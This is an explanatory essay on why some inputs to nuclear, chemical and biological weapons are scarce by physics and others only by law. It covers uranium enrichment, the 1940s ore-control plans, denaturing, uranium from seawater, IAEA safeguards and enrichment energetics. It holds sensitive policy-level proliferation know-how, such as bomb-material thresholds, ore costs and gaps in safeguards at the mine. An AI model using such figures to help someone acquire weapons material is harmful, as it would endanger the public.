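# Dangerous inputs that are scarce by nature and dangerous inputs that are scarce only by law

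## What makes an input scarce?

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, together called weapons of mass destruction, all depend on inputs, which are the materials, equipment and parts needed to build them. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop these weapons from spreading by restricting access to their inputs. Uranium fit for a bomb is scarce by nature. Uranium is widespread in rock and soil, but only a small fraction of it is the right isotope, and separating that isotope takes industrial-scale work. Many of the chemicals used in chemical weapons are made from common materials, as is synthetic DNA, so access to these inputs is limited mainly by law.

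The distinction between natural and legal scarcity matters most where enforcement is weak. Laws lapse, governments lose interest or collapse, and one country's rules may have no force in the next. The share of uranium-235 in natural uranium is practically the same everywhere and does not change when policies do. It remains an open question how much restraint can rest on natural scarcity and how much must depend on police, customs officers and inspectors.

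### Chemical and nuclear change

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, surrounded by electrons. The number of protons determines the element. *Isotopes* are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, so their nuclei differ in mass, but their chemistry is alike. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes of uranium. Tritium, or hydrogen-3 in the notation of LibreTexts' *Nuclear Reactions*, is a heavy isotope of hydrogen.

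In chemical reactions, atoms share or transfer electrons, but their nuclei do not change. McGraw-Hill's textbook chapter *Nuclear Reactions* gives this as the reason alchemists never turned lead into gold. Nuclear reactions, which alter the nucleus, can do it, but only in impractically small amounts. In the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other sometimes lose three of their 82 protons and become gold. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. These weighed 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram) in total, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

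Nuclear weapons need *fissile material*, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction and is chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and 99.3 per cent uranium-238. No chemical treatment can turn uranium-238 into uranium-235, so the two must be separated. *Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural level. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes it as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because the two isotopes have such similar chemical and physical properties.

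Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the mass of any uranium or plutonium isotope stays constant except in a reactor, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal what leaves it in product and waste. A tonne of natural uranium contains about seven kilograms of uranium-235, and no plant can extract more than that. International inspectors also use the balance between what enters and what leaves to check whether any material has gone missing.

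Plutonium occurs only in traces in nature, so a state that wants a stock has to make it, normally by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can then be separated chemically. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore rates plutonium separation as easier than uranium enrichment, although spent reactor fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

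Chemical and biological weapons face no such obstacle. Toxic chemicals are made of elements that industry handles by the tonne, and DNA also consists of common elements. Unlike uranium-235, organisms and viruses multiply, so one viable sample can become many. *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (Chyba, 2006) contrasted the "significant industrial bottlenecks" in the way of any nuclear programme with the "far less severe" ones in biology. Chyba did not think biological weapons were easy to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but still ran into trouble when it tried to turn an organism into something it could spread.

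In 1946, American planners based part of their case for international control of atomic energy on the fact that it depends on uranium rather than common materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since imagined the opposite situation, "easy nukes" that almost anyone could make.

### Natural, manufacturing and legal scarcity

An input is *naturally scarce* when physical facts make it hard to get, such as how little of an isotope exists or how fast it decays. Gold is a harmless example. Miners can reach only a limited amount, and chemistry cannot make more. A particle collider has made gold, but trillions of times too little for a piece of jewellery.

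*Manufacturing scarcity* exists where the raw materials are common but few organisations can turn them into the finished product. It can last for decades and then end quickly, in more than one place at once, as it did with aluminium. Aluminium is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, yet the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* puts its price before 1886 close to that of silver, because the metal binds tightly to oxygen and never occurs in pure form. American producers made 125 pounds of it in 1884. Scientific American's *Aluminum* had predicted in 1869 that somebody would find a cheap method as soon as industry wanted the metal in quantity. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall, working in a woodshed in Ohio, and Paul Héroult in France independently developed nearly the same electrical process.

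*Legal scarcity* exists where many people could make or buy an input and only the law makes it hard to get. New York's taxi medallion is a tin plate on the hood of a yellow cab, the only kind of cab that may pick up passengers who hail it anywhere in the city. Any metalworker could stamp one, but the law limits their number. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Unveils New, Celebratory Medallion to Mark the United States’ 250th Anniversary* (2026) traces the limit to a 1937 law, when the city sold 13,566 medallions at $10 each. The legal number today is 13,587. At the peak in 2013, a single medallion cost as much as $1.3 million, according to Washington Square News' *Trouble for taxis in a struggling industry* (2025).

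One product can be scarce in all three ways. Technetium-99m is a radioactive isotope that doctors use in more than 30 million scans a year, and hospitals obtain it from a parent isotope, molybdenum-99. It is naturally scarce because both isotopes decay quickly. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Current Trends in the Supply and Utilisation of Medical Radioisotopes* (2025) gives their *half-lives*, the time in which half of a radioactive material decays, as 66 hours for molybdenum-99 and 6 hours for technetium-99m. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, according to Radiology Today. About 17 per cent of a batch of molybdenum-99 is left after a week, and a sixteenth of a batch of technetium-99m after a day, so nobody can stockpile either isotope.

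Manufacturing adds a second limit. Six research reactors supply roughly 95 per cent of the world's molybdenum-99, and five of them started up between 1957 and 1974. When a Canadian reactor that then made much of the supply shut down without warning in 2008–2009, hospitals in many countries cancelled appointments. Safety and transport rules are a third, smaller burden because they raise the cost of a product that has to move fast. If governments scrapped those rules, the isotope would probably become somewhat cheaper, but its half-life would be the same and there would still be six main reactors.

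### Scarcity as a ratio

*Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) gives the classic economic definition of scarcity as "limitation in relation to demand". Rarity alone is therefore not enough to make a thing scarce. Good eggs are scarce because there are too few to go round, while bad eggs are much rarer but not scarce, because nobody wants them. In another of Robbins's examples, the British munitions industry had the same guns and lathes just after the 1918 armistice took effect as it had just before, but the need for them had gone.

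Scarcity in this sense is the amount needed divided by the amount available, so it falls when supply grows or need shrinks. Aluminium became less scarce because supply grew when Hall's company cut its price from $4.86 a pound in 1888 to 78 cents in 1893. New York taxi medallions became less scarce because demand fell. CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* reported a sale at $241,000 in 2017, with the city's cap unchanged at 13,587. Passengers had moved to Uber and Lyft, whose cars needed no medallion, and yellow cabs' share of trips had dropped from 68 to 48 per cent in a year. By 2025 the price was between $90,000 and $200,000. Switching from a restricted input to an unrestricted one that serves the same purpose is called *substitution*, and it can make a legal restriction ineffective even when everyone obeys the law.

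Substitution can also make a dangerous input easier to restrict. Makers of the medical isotope molybdenum-99 used to irradiate targets of highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235 and could also be used in a weapon. Governments pressed them to switch to low-enriched uranium. The main producers in the Netherlands and South Africa had done so by 2018, and the Belgian one by early 2023. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that the new targets yield less molybdenum-99 per run and leave more waste. But medicine now needs much less highly enriched uranium, so governments can restrict it with less harm to patients.

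The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon is uncertain, so any claim about its scarcity is uncertain too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, holds that nobody can rule out the possibility of a bomb above a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium. Acton reports that some experts think even a fairly unsophisticated state could build one with less. If they are right, existing stocks would be enough for more weapons than the official figures imply.

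### The removed-enforcement test

Because the three kinds of scarcity overlap, a label is a poor guide to how long a barrier would hold. The *removed-enforcement test* is more definite. It involves working out who could obtain an input, and how soon, if every legal control on it stopped. Anyone with a car could start picking up passengers in New York the same day, but ending every mining and trading law would not increase the amount of gold in the ground.

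A *precursor* is a chemical used to make another, controlled chemical. *Scheduling* means placing a named substance on a legal list that restricts its production, sale or export. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, uses such lists. In *synthesis screening*, makers of synthetic DNA or RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is.

The table applies the test to seven inputs. Every entry is a first guess, and evidence from history and measurement may overturn it.

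| Input | First guess: main kind of scarcity | First guess: who could obtain it | First guess: how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Legal; the ore itself is plentiful | Most states and many companies | Months from working mines, years from new ones |
| Enriched uranium | Natural and manufacturing | To make: states with enrichment plants. To take: whoever could reach existing stocks | Years for a new maker; far sooner from stocks |
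| Tritium | Natural | States with suitable reactors | Years for a new maker |
| Special alloys | Manufacturing | Buyers with money; few new makers | Soon to buy, years to make |
| Advanced chips | Manufacturing | Buyers with money; very few new makers | Soon to buy, many years to make |
| Chemical precursors | Legal | Most chemical firms and many other buyers | Soon |
| Pathogens | Legal, with skill as a further limit | Many trained biologists | Soon for some organisms; a usable weapon is harder |

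Uranium ore seems surprisingly common. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* reports 7,934,500 tonnes of identified recoverable uranium at the start of 2023, enough for strong growth in nuclear power through 2050 and beyond, provided companies invest in new mines. The total covers uranium that miners could recover at market prices of up to $260 a kilogram, so it depends partly on price.

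Whether enriched uranium is scarce by nature depends on whether it must be made or can be stolen. Making it is difficult. Acton counted 14 states with enrichment plants in 2016, put the cost of developing the technology at a few hundred million dollars or more, and judged that most experts would not expect a non-state group to produce fissile material. But the Union of Concerned Scientists gives world stocks in 2024 as 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. Guards and locks, not the difficulty of production, protect those stocks from theft, and they are part of the enforcement that the test removes. Tritium stocks, by contrast, shrink by more than 5 per cent each year unless replenished, because tritium has a half-life of about twelve years.

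Ending export controls on alloys and chips would let new customers order from existing factories immediately, but the number of factories would stay the same for years.

The test wrongly treats law and manufacturing as separate barriers, when one often supports the other. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, supplies the centrifuges for enrichment plants in the United States and France under terms that keep the classified design from the operators. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea run centrifuges based on technology acquired illicitly from the same consortium. Secrecy laws and export rules therefore account for some of the difficulty of enrichment. If they disappeared, the number of states able to enrich uranium would probably not change in the first year, but it could be quite different after twenty.

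## Could control of uranium ore have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons?

Mines now produce uranium in large quantities, and the limits on who may buy it are mainly legal. In 1944 the supply looked much smaller. Uranium had few uses before the war, so prospectors had hardly searched for it and knew of only a handful of rich deposits. That June the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, a secret agency for securing uranium and thorium outside their own territory. Its most important source was the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore then known. A country without ore could not start a nuclear programme, however good its physicists were, so a monopoly seemed likely to stop the bomb from spreading, with no need for inspectors or anyone else's consent.

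### The Trust's share of the world's ore

Major General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and chaired the Combined Development Trust. Groves (1945) told Secretary of War Robert Patterson in a secret letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

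The Trust's position was weaker in unmined deposits. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon exploit, the British Empire controlled 60 per cent, all of it in South Africa, and Sweden had the rest. Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it did not care about cost. The Trust's group held only 35 per cent of these, in the United States and India, while Russia and Argentina shared the other 65 per cent. Groves conceded that the Trust could never control all of the world's uranium and thorium through trade or politics, and he called all the figures rough approximations.

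In the letter, Groves also assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic energy project. This amount matters more than the percentages, because market share is important to a company that wants to set the price of uranium, but a government that wants a bomb needs a fixed amount, which it can get from a small mine that nobody else would bother with. Controlling 97 per cent of output is no protection if the other 3 per cent, or one new mine, comes to 100 tons.

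Much of the Trust's control was also political, so it could be lost when governments changed. Groves counted South African ore as the Empire's and Indian ore as the Trust group's. India became independent in 1947 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs from its own uranium by the end of the 1980s and then dismantled them.

### Where the Soviet ore came from

In 1945 Groves was telling American politicians that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had suggested three or four years. Groves's forecast depended partly on ore. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, had cited Groves as saying that Russia had no uranium. Groves was more careful in the December letter, where he wrote that Russia had ore, but that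 it was far inferior to the Trust's and in all probability unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years later. Stalin's government had disregarded the costs and found ore outside its own borders. In his letter, Groves had listed possible future sources as far away as Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but he mentioned neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany. Ten days before he signed it, Czechoslovakia had agreed to supply the Soviet Union with uranium from Jáchymov, the mining town whose ore Marie Curie had used to extract radium. Across the mountains in Saxony, Soviet geologists found uranium in exhausted silver mines. American troops had held parts of Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia until July 1945, when they withdrew to the agreed occupation zones. The authorities drafted many of East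 Germany's miners, and by the end of the 1940s the country was producing more uranium than the Soviet Union's own mines. It had produced more than 200,000 tonnes by 1990.

Ore control had some effect. Soviet physicists were badly short of uranium in 1945 until a search party under Yuli Khariton found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, close to Groves's minimum stock. Khariton remembered Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, saying that the find had saved about a year. A tighter monopoly might have added a year or two to the Soviet effort, but it is hard to see how it could have added sixteen, because the Soviet Union had deposits in Central Asia and was willing to pay to mine them. Groves had also underrated Soviet industry and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned, so ore explains only part of the mistaken forecast.

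### The Acheson–Lilienthal argument

A few weeks after Groves's letter, a second group of Americans began work on a very different plan based on the same facts. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy, with Groves among its members. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published their work, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on 28 March 1946.

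The board began with the idea that the problem had boundaries. If people could soon hope to get atomic energy from "clay or iron or some other common material", protecting against its misuse would be vastly harder. The board then explained why physics ruled this out.

Nuclear reactions release energy on a large scale only in the lightest and heaviest elements. Light nuclei release it when they fuse, as in the sun, but the board thought that nobody would be able to maintain such reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. Heavy nuclei release it when they split. Perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus could split, but uranium is the only natural substance in which each split sets off others, so that the reaction sustains itself. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, but someone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use it to turn thorium into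 an explosive material. The board therefore wanted to control thorium as well, in case some uranium escaped control.

The consultants accepted that uranium and thorium are distributed "with relative abundance throughout the world" and that prospectors would find many new sources. But they understood from the experts that high concentrations occur only under very special geological conditions, so only relatively limited areas would have to be surveyed, entered and eventually controlled. Control would also disturb little existing business, because the two metals had few commercial uses at the time. The consultants claimed only that these arrangements would hold for the next decade or two, and they expected that governments could add other materials later if science made them dangerous.

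The last step was to create an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and keep searching for new ore. Besides keeping ore out of the wrong hands, this would make inspection easier. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reasoned that a forbidden mine is much easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted one. Inspectors would not have to work out what each state's mines were really for, because any mine not run by the Authority would be a danger signal whatever its purpose. The report even suggested that the Authority might leave certain deposits alone if their output was too hard to audit. It foresaw no large-scale inspection apart from the control of raw materials.

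The Trust's approach could work only if ore was so rare that two governments could hold nearly all of it. The Authority needed ore to be only rare enough, and mining conspicuous enough, for surveyors to notice an unauthorized mine. But it also needed every government's consent, including a permanent right to send geologists anywhere. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union refused it. The Authority has therefore never been tested in practice, although its two premises have been tested for eighty years.

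The premise about physics has held. Every nuclear weapon ever exploded has depended on uranium, either for its uranium-235 or as the starting point for plutonium or another fissile material. The board was too pessimistic about fusion, since the United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952. But that device needed a fission bomb to trigger it, so it also depended on uranium. Nobody has since found a way to get atomic energy from clay or iron.

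The premise about geology failed because the board had treated rich ore and useful ore as nearly the same thing. Cheap ore does occur in few places. According to the NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), only four countries reported any uranium that miners could recover for less than $40 a kilogram, and Kazakhstan had 75 per cent of it. A single Australian deposit, Olympic Dam, contains 17 per cent of the world's identified resources. But a weapons programme does not need cheap ore. The same survey added or increased higher-cost resources in Bulgaria, Cameroon, Egypt, India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and such deposits would be good enough for a government that cared more about getting a bomb than about the price.

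### Denaturing

The consultants also hoped to make some fissile material safe to hand out. The Authority would *denature* it by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. The recipient could not remove the added isotope chemically. The Authority would then lease denatured plutonium or uranium-235 to countries for research reactors and, some years later, for power stations. It would keep for itself the production plants, which the board considered the most dangerous part of the industry.

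Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic explosives harmless. After consulting the State Department, Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project veterans to correct the impression. The government released their statement on 9 April 1946, and the text appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The signatories included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both sat on the board. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that in some cases it would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

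They also estimated how long the protection would last. To reverse denaturing, a country would need an isotope separation plant of the same general type as the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the country already had a plant, the delay would be some months. The Department of State statement therefore advised against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

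Low-enriched uranium is in effect denatured uranium-235, diluted with so much uranium-238 that a bomb is impractical, and reactors all over the world run on it. As the signatories pointed out, its safety depends on who has an enrichment plant. Plutonium turned out to be much harder to denature. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that the government later described as reactor-grade, and the IAEA now applies its eight-kilogram threshold to plutonium of almost any isotopic mixture. Denaturing does create a real physical barrier, but a weaker and less uniform one than the word suggested to the public.

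### How much uranium there is now

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA publish a survey of uranium, known as the Red Book, about every two years. According to World Nuclear News' summary of the latest edition, *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026), the world had more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium recoverable for under $260 a kilogram at the start of 2025, 2.1 per cent more than two years before. The World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production* gives a slightly lower total of 7.8 million tonnes, citing the same edition. Mines produced 61,924 tonnes in 2024, the most since 2006, mainly because companies restarted idle capacity and expanded existing mines, especially in Canada.

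Production is also more widespread than Groves expected. World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says* lists 17 producing countries in 2022. Kazakhstan, a Soviet republic in Groves's time, produced 43 per cent of the total. Australia, which Groves did not mention, has the largest resources. Argentina, where he expected a large part of the world's low-grade uranium to be, holds only a small share.

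The IAEA's "significant quantity" shows how little of this a weapons programme would need. This is the agency's name for its bomb thresholds, and for natural uranium it is ten tonnes. Ten tonnes contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly three times the 25 kilograms that the agency sets for highly enriched uranium, which leaves room for the part that a plant fails to extract. The comparison with mining is then simple:

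61,924 tonnes a year ÷ 10 tonnes = about 6,190 significant quantities a year.

At that rate, the world's mines produced a significant quantity of uranium every 85 minutes in 2024, and Groves's 100 tons in about 13 hours. If inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of the uranium mined in a year, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be 62 tonnes, or six significant quantities. No national customs service or international agency could track a bulk commodity accurately enough for the errors not to matter.

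Price is not much of an obstacle either. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national atomic company, sold its uranium concentrate for an average of $67.88 a pound in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Kazakh national atomic company boosts uranium output 9 pct in H1* (2026). The trade quotes prices per pound of uranium oxide, so this is about $176 per kilogram of uranium by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's conversion. Ten tonnes would therefore cost less than $2 million, which is under a hundredth of the cost of developing enrichment technology, a later and far harder step.

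Uranium can still be scarce for power stations. Demand could more than double by 2050, and the 2024 Red Book warned that total use might exceed the known resources by the 2080s if nuclear power grows fast. New mines take many years to open, and companies will not invest in them unless prices stay high. But even a worldwide shortage of uranium for power stations would leave enough for thousands of weapons, because reactors use far more uranium than weapons require.

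### Uranium from seawater

The uranium in the ocean would ultimately defeat any plan that relied on geology. *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that seawater holds about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, which rivers constantly replenish. The article puts this at more than 1,000 times the reserves on land, but the ratio is nearer 550 using the latest Red Book figure. Extraction is difficult because the uranium is so dilute, at about 3.3 parts per billion. Even perfect extraction would need about three cubic kilometres of seawater to yield ten tonnes.

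Researchers have worked for decades on extracting uranium from seawater, mostly with fibres that uranium sticks to, but nobody has yet used the method commercially. In 2018 the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it had made five grams of uranium concentrate this way. China has since extracted uranium at the kilogram scale in the open ocean, according to a government report described in Xinhua's *China seeks to expand extraction of strategic minerals from seawater* (2026). A significant quantity of natural uranium is still roughly ten thousand times larger.

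Costs are much less certain. TechRadar's *China just announced it extracted 1000g of uranium from just seawater* notes that the Chinese officials published no figures for efficiency, energy use or cost per kilogram. New Scientist's *New way to pull uranium from water can help nuclear power push* reports the lowest published estimate, about $83 per kilogram of uranium for an electrical method tested in a laboratory, compared with about $205 for fibres and similar materials and $360 for earlier electrical methods. The $83 estimate is less than half the current price of mined uranium. However, the apparatus held only about a litre of seawater at a time, and the estimate leaves out most of the costs of working at sea, such as those caused by storms, corrosion and marine growth.

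SuperCritical Materials, a Texas company that has licensed the Pacific Northwest technology, has the most ambitious commercial plan. In World Nuclear News' *The challenge of securing uranium from seawater* (2026), its chief executive, Canon Bryan, describes piers in the Gulf of Mexico that would expose 10,000 tonnes of fibre a year to about 250 cubic kilometres of seawater. Each installation would produce 1.85 million pounds of uranium a year. Bryan expects it to be profitable at today's prices. He also expects an investment decision in 2029 and a first industrial plant in 2033.

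The fibre would have to be very efficient to meet those figures. At 3.3 parts per billion, 250 cubic kilometres of seawater hold about 845 tonnes of uranium. If Bryan's pounds are pounds of uranium oxide, as is usual in the trade, the plant would have to capture about 85 per cent of that uranium. If they are pounds of uranium metal, it would have to capture practically all of it. The company's claim about profit is a forecast, made at the stage of a preliminary economic assessment while the company is looking for investors.

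Even complete success in extracting uranium from seawater would change less for weapons than for electricity. It would give any country with a coast a source of uranium that no foreign trust could buy up, but ore on land is already cheap and plentiful enough for a weapons programme. A government trying to keep its programme secret would also have little reason to choose a method that requires cubic kilometres of water and rows of piers.

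### What safeguards on ore can still do

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material, called *safeguards*, are lightest at the mine. Countries under comprehensive agreements report their exports and imports of uranium concentrate, but detailed accounting starts later, once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from 1997, also declare the location and capacity of their uranium mines and concentration plants and let inspectors visit.

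This preserves part of the Acheson–Lilienthal idea. Mining is lawful today, so a mine alone is no longer a danger signal, but an undeclared mine is, as is a purchase of uranium by a country with no reactor that could use it. Inspectors can compare what a country mines and imports with what its declared plants consume. An unexplained difference gives them a reason to ask questions years before there is any fissile material to look for.

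The signal is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 1963 and 1964 Argentina sold Israel between 80 and 100 tons of uranium concentrate, again about the size of Groves's minimum stock. Canadian intelligence found out and told the British, who told the Americans. American diplomats confirmed the sale and repeatedly asked Israel what the uranium was for, but got no clear answer. The discovery strengthened their suspicion that the Dimona reactor served a weapons programme, but it did not stop the programme. Most historians believe Israel had its first nuclear weapons by 1967.

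Signals from the ore trade can also be false. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa as evidence of a revived weapons programme. The IAEA examined documents describing a sale by Niger and told the United Nations Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were not authentic. Iraq already had hundreds of tonnes of uranium concentrate in storage, which the agency had known about and kept under seal for years. Iraq had no working plant to enrich it.

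## How much of the scarcity of isotopes is set by physics?

Natural uranium is cheap and plentiful, but only a small fraction of it is uranium-235, and plutonium and tritium hardly occur in nature. These obstacles are physical, and no law can remove them. How hard they are to overcome is less certain, because the effort of separating or making an isotope depends on the method as well as on the atoms.

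### Dilution and absence

Both obstacles come from radioactive decay. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, roughly the age of the earth, so about half of the original amount remains. Uranium-235 decays more than six times as fast, and little more than 1 per cent of it remains. Uranium-235 made up almost a quarter of all uranium when the earth formed, and nearly 4 per cent two billion years ago, about the same share as in modern reactor fuel. Around that time, groundwater seeping through rich ore at Oklo in Gabon started a chain reaction, and natural reactors ran there on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The share is now 0.7 per cent, which is too low for ore and ordinary water to start a chain reaction.

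Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so any present when the earth formed decayed long ago. Tritium's half-life is only 12.3 years. Cosmic rays constantly make a little of it in the upper atmosphere, but decay removes it just as fast. Loy (2024), in *Tritium Matters*, estimates that this leaves about 3.8 kilograms worldwide.

Making tritium or plutonium in quantity takes a reactor, and each new atom uses up a neutron. A tritium atom weighs about an eightieth as much as a plutonium atom, so making a gram of tritium uses up about as many neutrons as making 80 grams of plutonium. This helps to explain the commercial price of tritium. *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile's Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio, 2026) gives that price as $30,000 a gram. Beldio is responsible for modernising the production of weapons materials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains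 US warheads.

Chemistry is almost no help in separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. According to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a French process exploited a very slight difference in how the two isotopes react, but it got no further than a pilot plant. Every commercial method has relied on the difference in mass. Uranium-238 has three more neutrons, which make its atoms 1.27 per cent heavier. In uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, the molecules differ in mass by less than 1 per cent.

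Dilution alone does not make an isotope hard to get. Deuterium, the hydrogen isotope with one neutron, accounts for about one hydrogen atom in 6,400, making it about 45 times more dilute than uranium-235. But a deuterium atom weighs twice as much as an ordinary hydrogen atom, which makes separation so much easier that industry has produced heavy water, which contains deuterium, by the tonne since the 1940s. Uranium-235 is harder to obtain because uranium-238 is so similar to it. Beldio, who calls tritium indispensable to modern warheads, regards deuterium as no barrier at all.

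### The least energy that separation can take

Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on the energy that any separation needs, whatever the method. Two gases in the same container mix by themselves, and their *entropy*, a measure of disorder, rises as they do so. Separating them lowers the entropy again, and this takes an amount of work at least equal to the fall in entropy multiplied by the temperature. For a mixture of two isotopes, the entropy of mixing is

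S = −R [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

per mole, a mole being about 6 × 10²³ atoms or molecules. Here x is the share of uranium-235, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin.

Ruiz and Rinaldi (2017), in *Entropy of the Isotopic Enrichment Process for 235UF6/238UF6*, applied this formula to a plant that makes fuel with 3.5 per cent uranium-235. They found that, for each mole of product, the total entropy of the product and waste was 0.322 joules per kelvin lower than that of the uranium going in. At room temperature this corresponds to about 0.4 kilojoules per kilogram of enriched uranium.

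Many reactors now use richer fuel, with about 4.5 per cent uranium-235. The minimum is lowest if the plant takes a small amount of product from a huge batch of natural uranium, so that the rest hardly changes. In that case the entropy formula gives the least work per mole of product as

W = RT [p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))]

where p is the share of uranium-235 in the product (0.045), f is its share in the feed (0.0071) and T is the temperature (298 kelvin, or 25°C). The part in brackets comes to 0.083 − 0.037 = 0.046, and RT is 2,479 joules per mole, so the work is about 114 joules per mole. A kilogram of uranium contains 4.2 moles. The minimum is therefore about 480 joules, or half a kilojoule, per kilogram.

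A real plant has to avoid wasting uranium, and might extract uranium-235 until the waste contains only 0.25 per cent of it. This raises the minimum to about 650 joules, which is still only enough energy to lift the kilogram of uranium 66 metres.

The thermodynamic limit is a poor guide to practical difficulty because it depends on how dilute an isotope is, but not on how closely the isotope resembles the atoms around it. By the same formula, pure deuterium needs almost 200 times as much work per atom as uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, yet deuterium is far easier to obtain.

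### What commercial plants use

Plant operators measure enrichment in *separative work units*, or SWU, which they calculate from the amounts and concentrations of the uranium going in and coming out. This is not work in the physicist's sense, according to Energy Education's *Separative work unit*. The World Nuclear Association says each SWU takes about 50 kilowatt-hours in modern centrifuge plants and took about 2,500 in older gaseous diffusion plants. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235 takes about 6.9 SWU if the waste contains 0.25 per cent.

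| Energy to make 1 kg of uranium at 4.5 per cent, with 0.25 per cent in the waste | Kilojoules | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic minimum | 0.65 | 1 |
| Modern centrifuge plant | 1.2 million | 1.9 million |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 62 million | 95 million |

The minimum assumes a perfectly reversible process, which loses nothing to friction or heat. In a real plant, each step changes the mixture only slightly, so the gas must pass through many steps, and almost all the energy used to move it becomes waste heat. In the early 1970s, the American diffusion plants needed about 6,000 megawatts at full capacity, as much as the people of Philadelphia, San Francisco and Denver used together.

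The fiftyfold fall in energy use since then came entirely from better technique, because the isotopes themselves have not changed. In theory, energy use could fall much further. Another fiftyfold improvement, perhaps from the laser methods now under development, would still leave enrichment using nearly 40,000 times the minimum energy. But that minimum is only a lower bound, and the similarity of the two isotopes may keep every workable method far above it.

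Energy is no longer the main expense. Reed, in *The Devil's Work*, gives an average price of about $100 per SWU for American power reactors in 2021. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one SWU costs $5 in a centrifuge plant. In a diffusion plant it would cost $250, more than twice the whole price. The market price fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in early 2016, mostly because demand fell after the Fukushima accident while plants kept running, and had risen to $92 by early 2022. Because most of the cost now lies in building the plant and its machines, much of the scarcity of enriched uranium is manufacturing scarcity.

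Cheap ore also slightly reduces the enrichment work. A plant that starts with 9.4 kilograms of natural uranium needs 8.9 SWU to make a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent. If it starts with 10.4 kilograms and leaves more uranium-235 in the waste, it needs 7.9 SWU.

Lower costs have not yet led many more countries to enrich uranium. *Fissile material stocks*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, lists fourteen countries with enrichment plants, the same number that Acton counted for 2016. Market prices are a poor guide to a newcomer's costs, however, because they reflect what established companies charge for enrichment at existing plants. Export controls and secrecy also keep newcomers out, so the steady number is not evidence that physics alone is stopping them.

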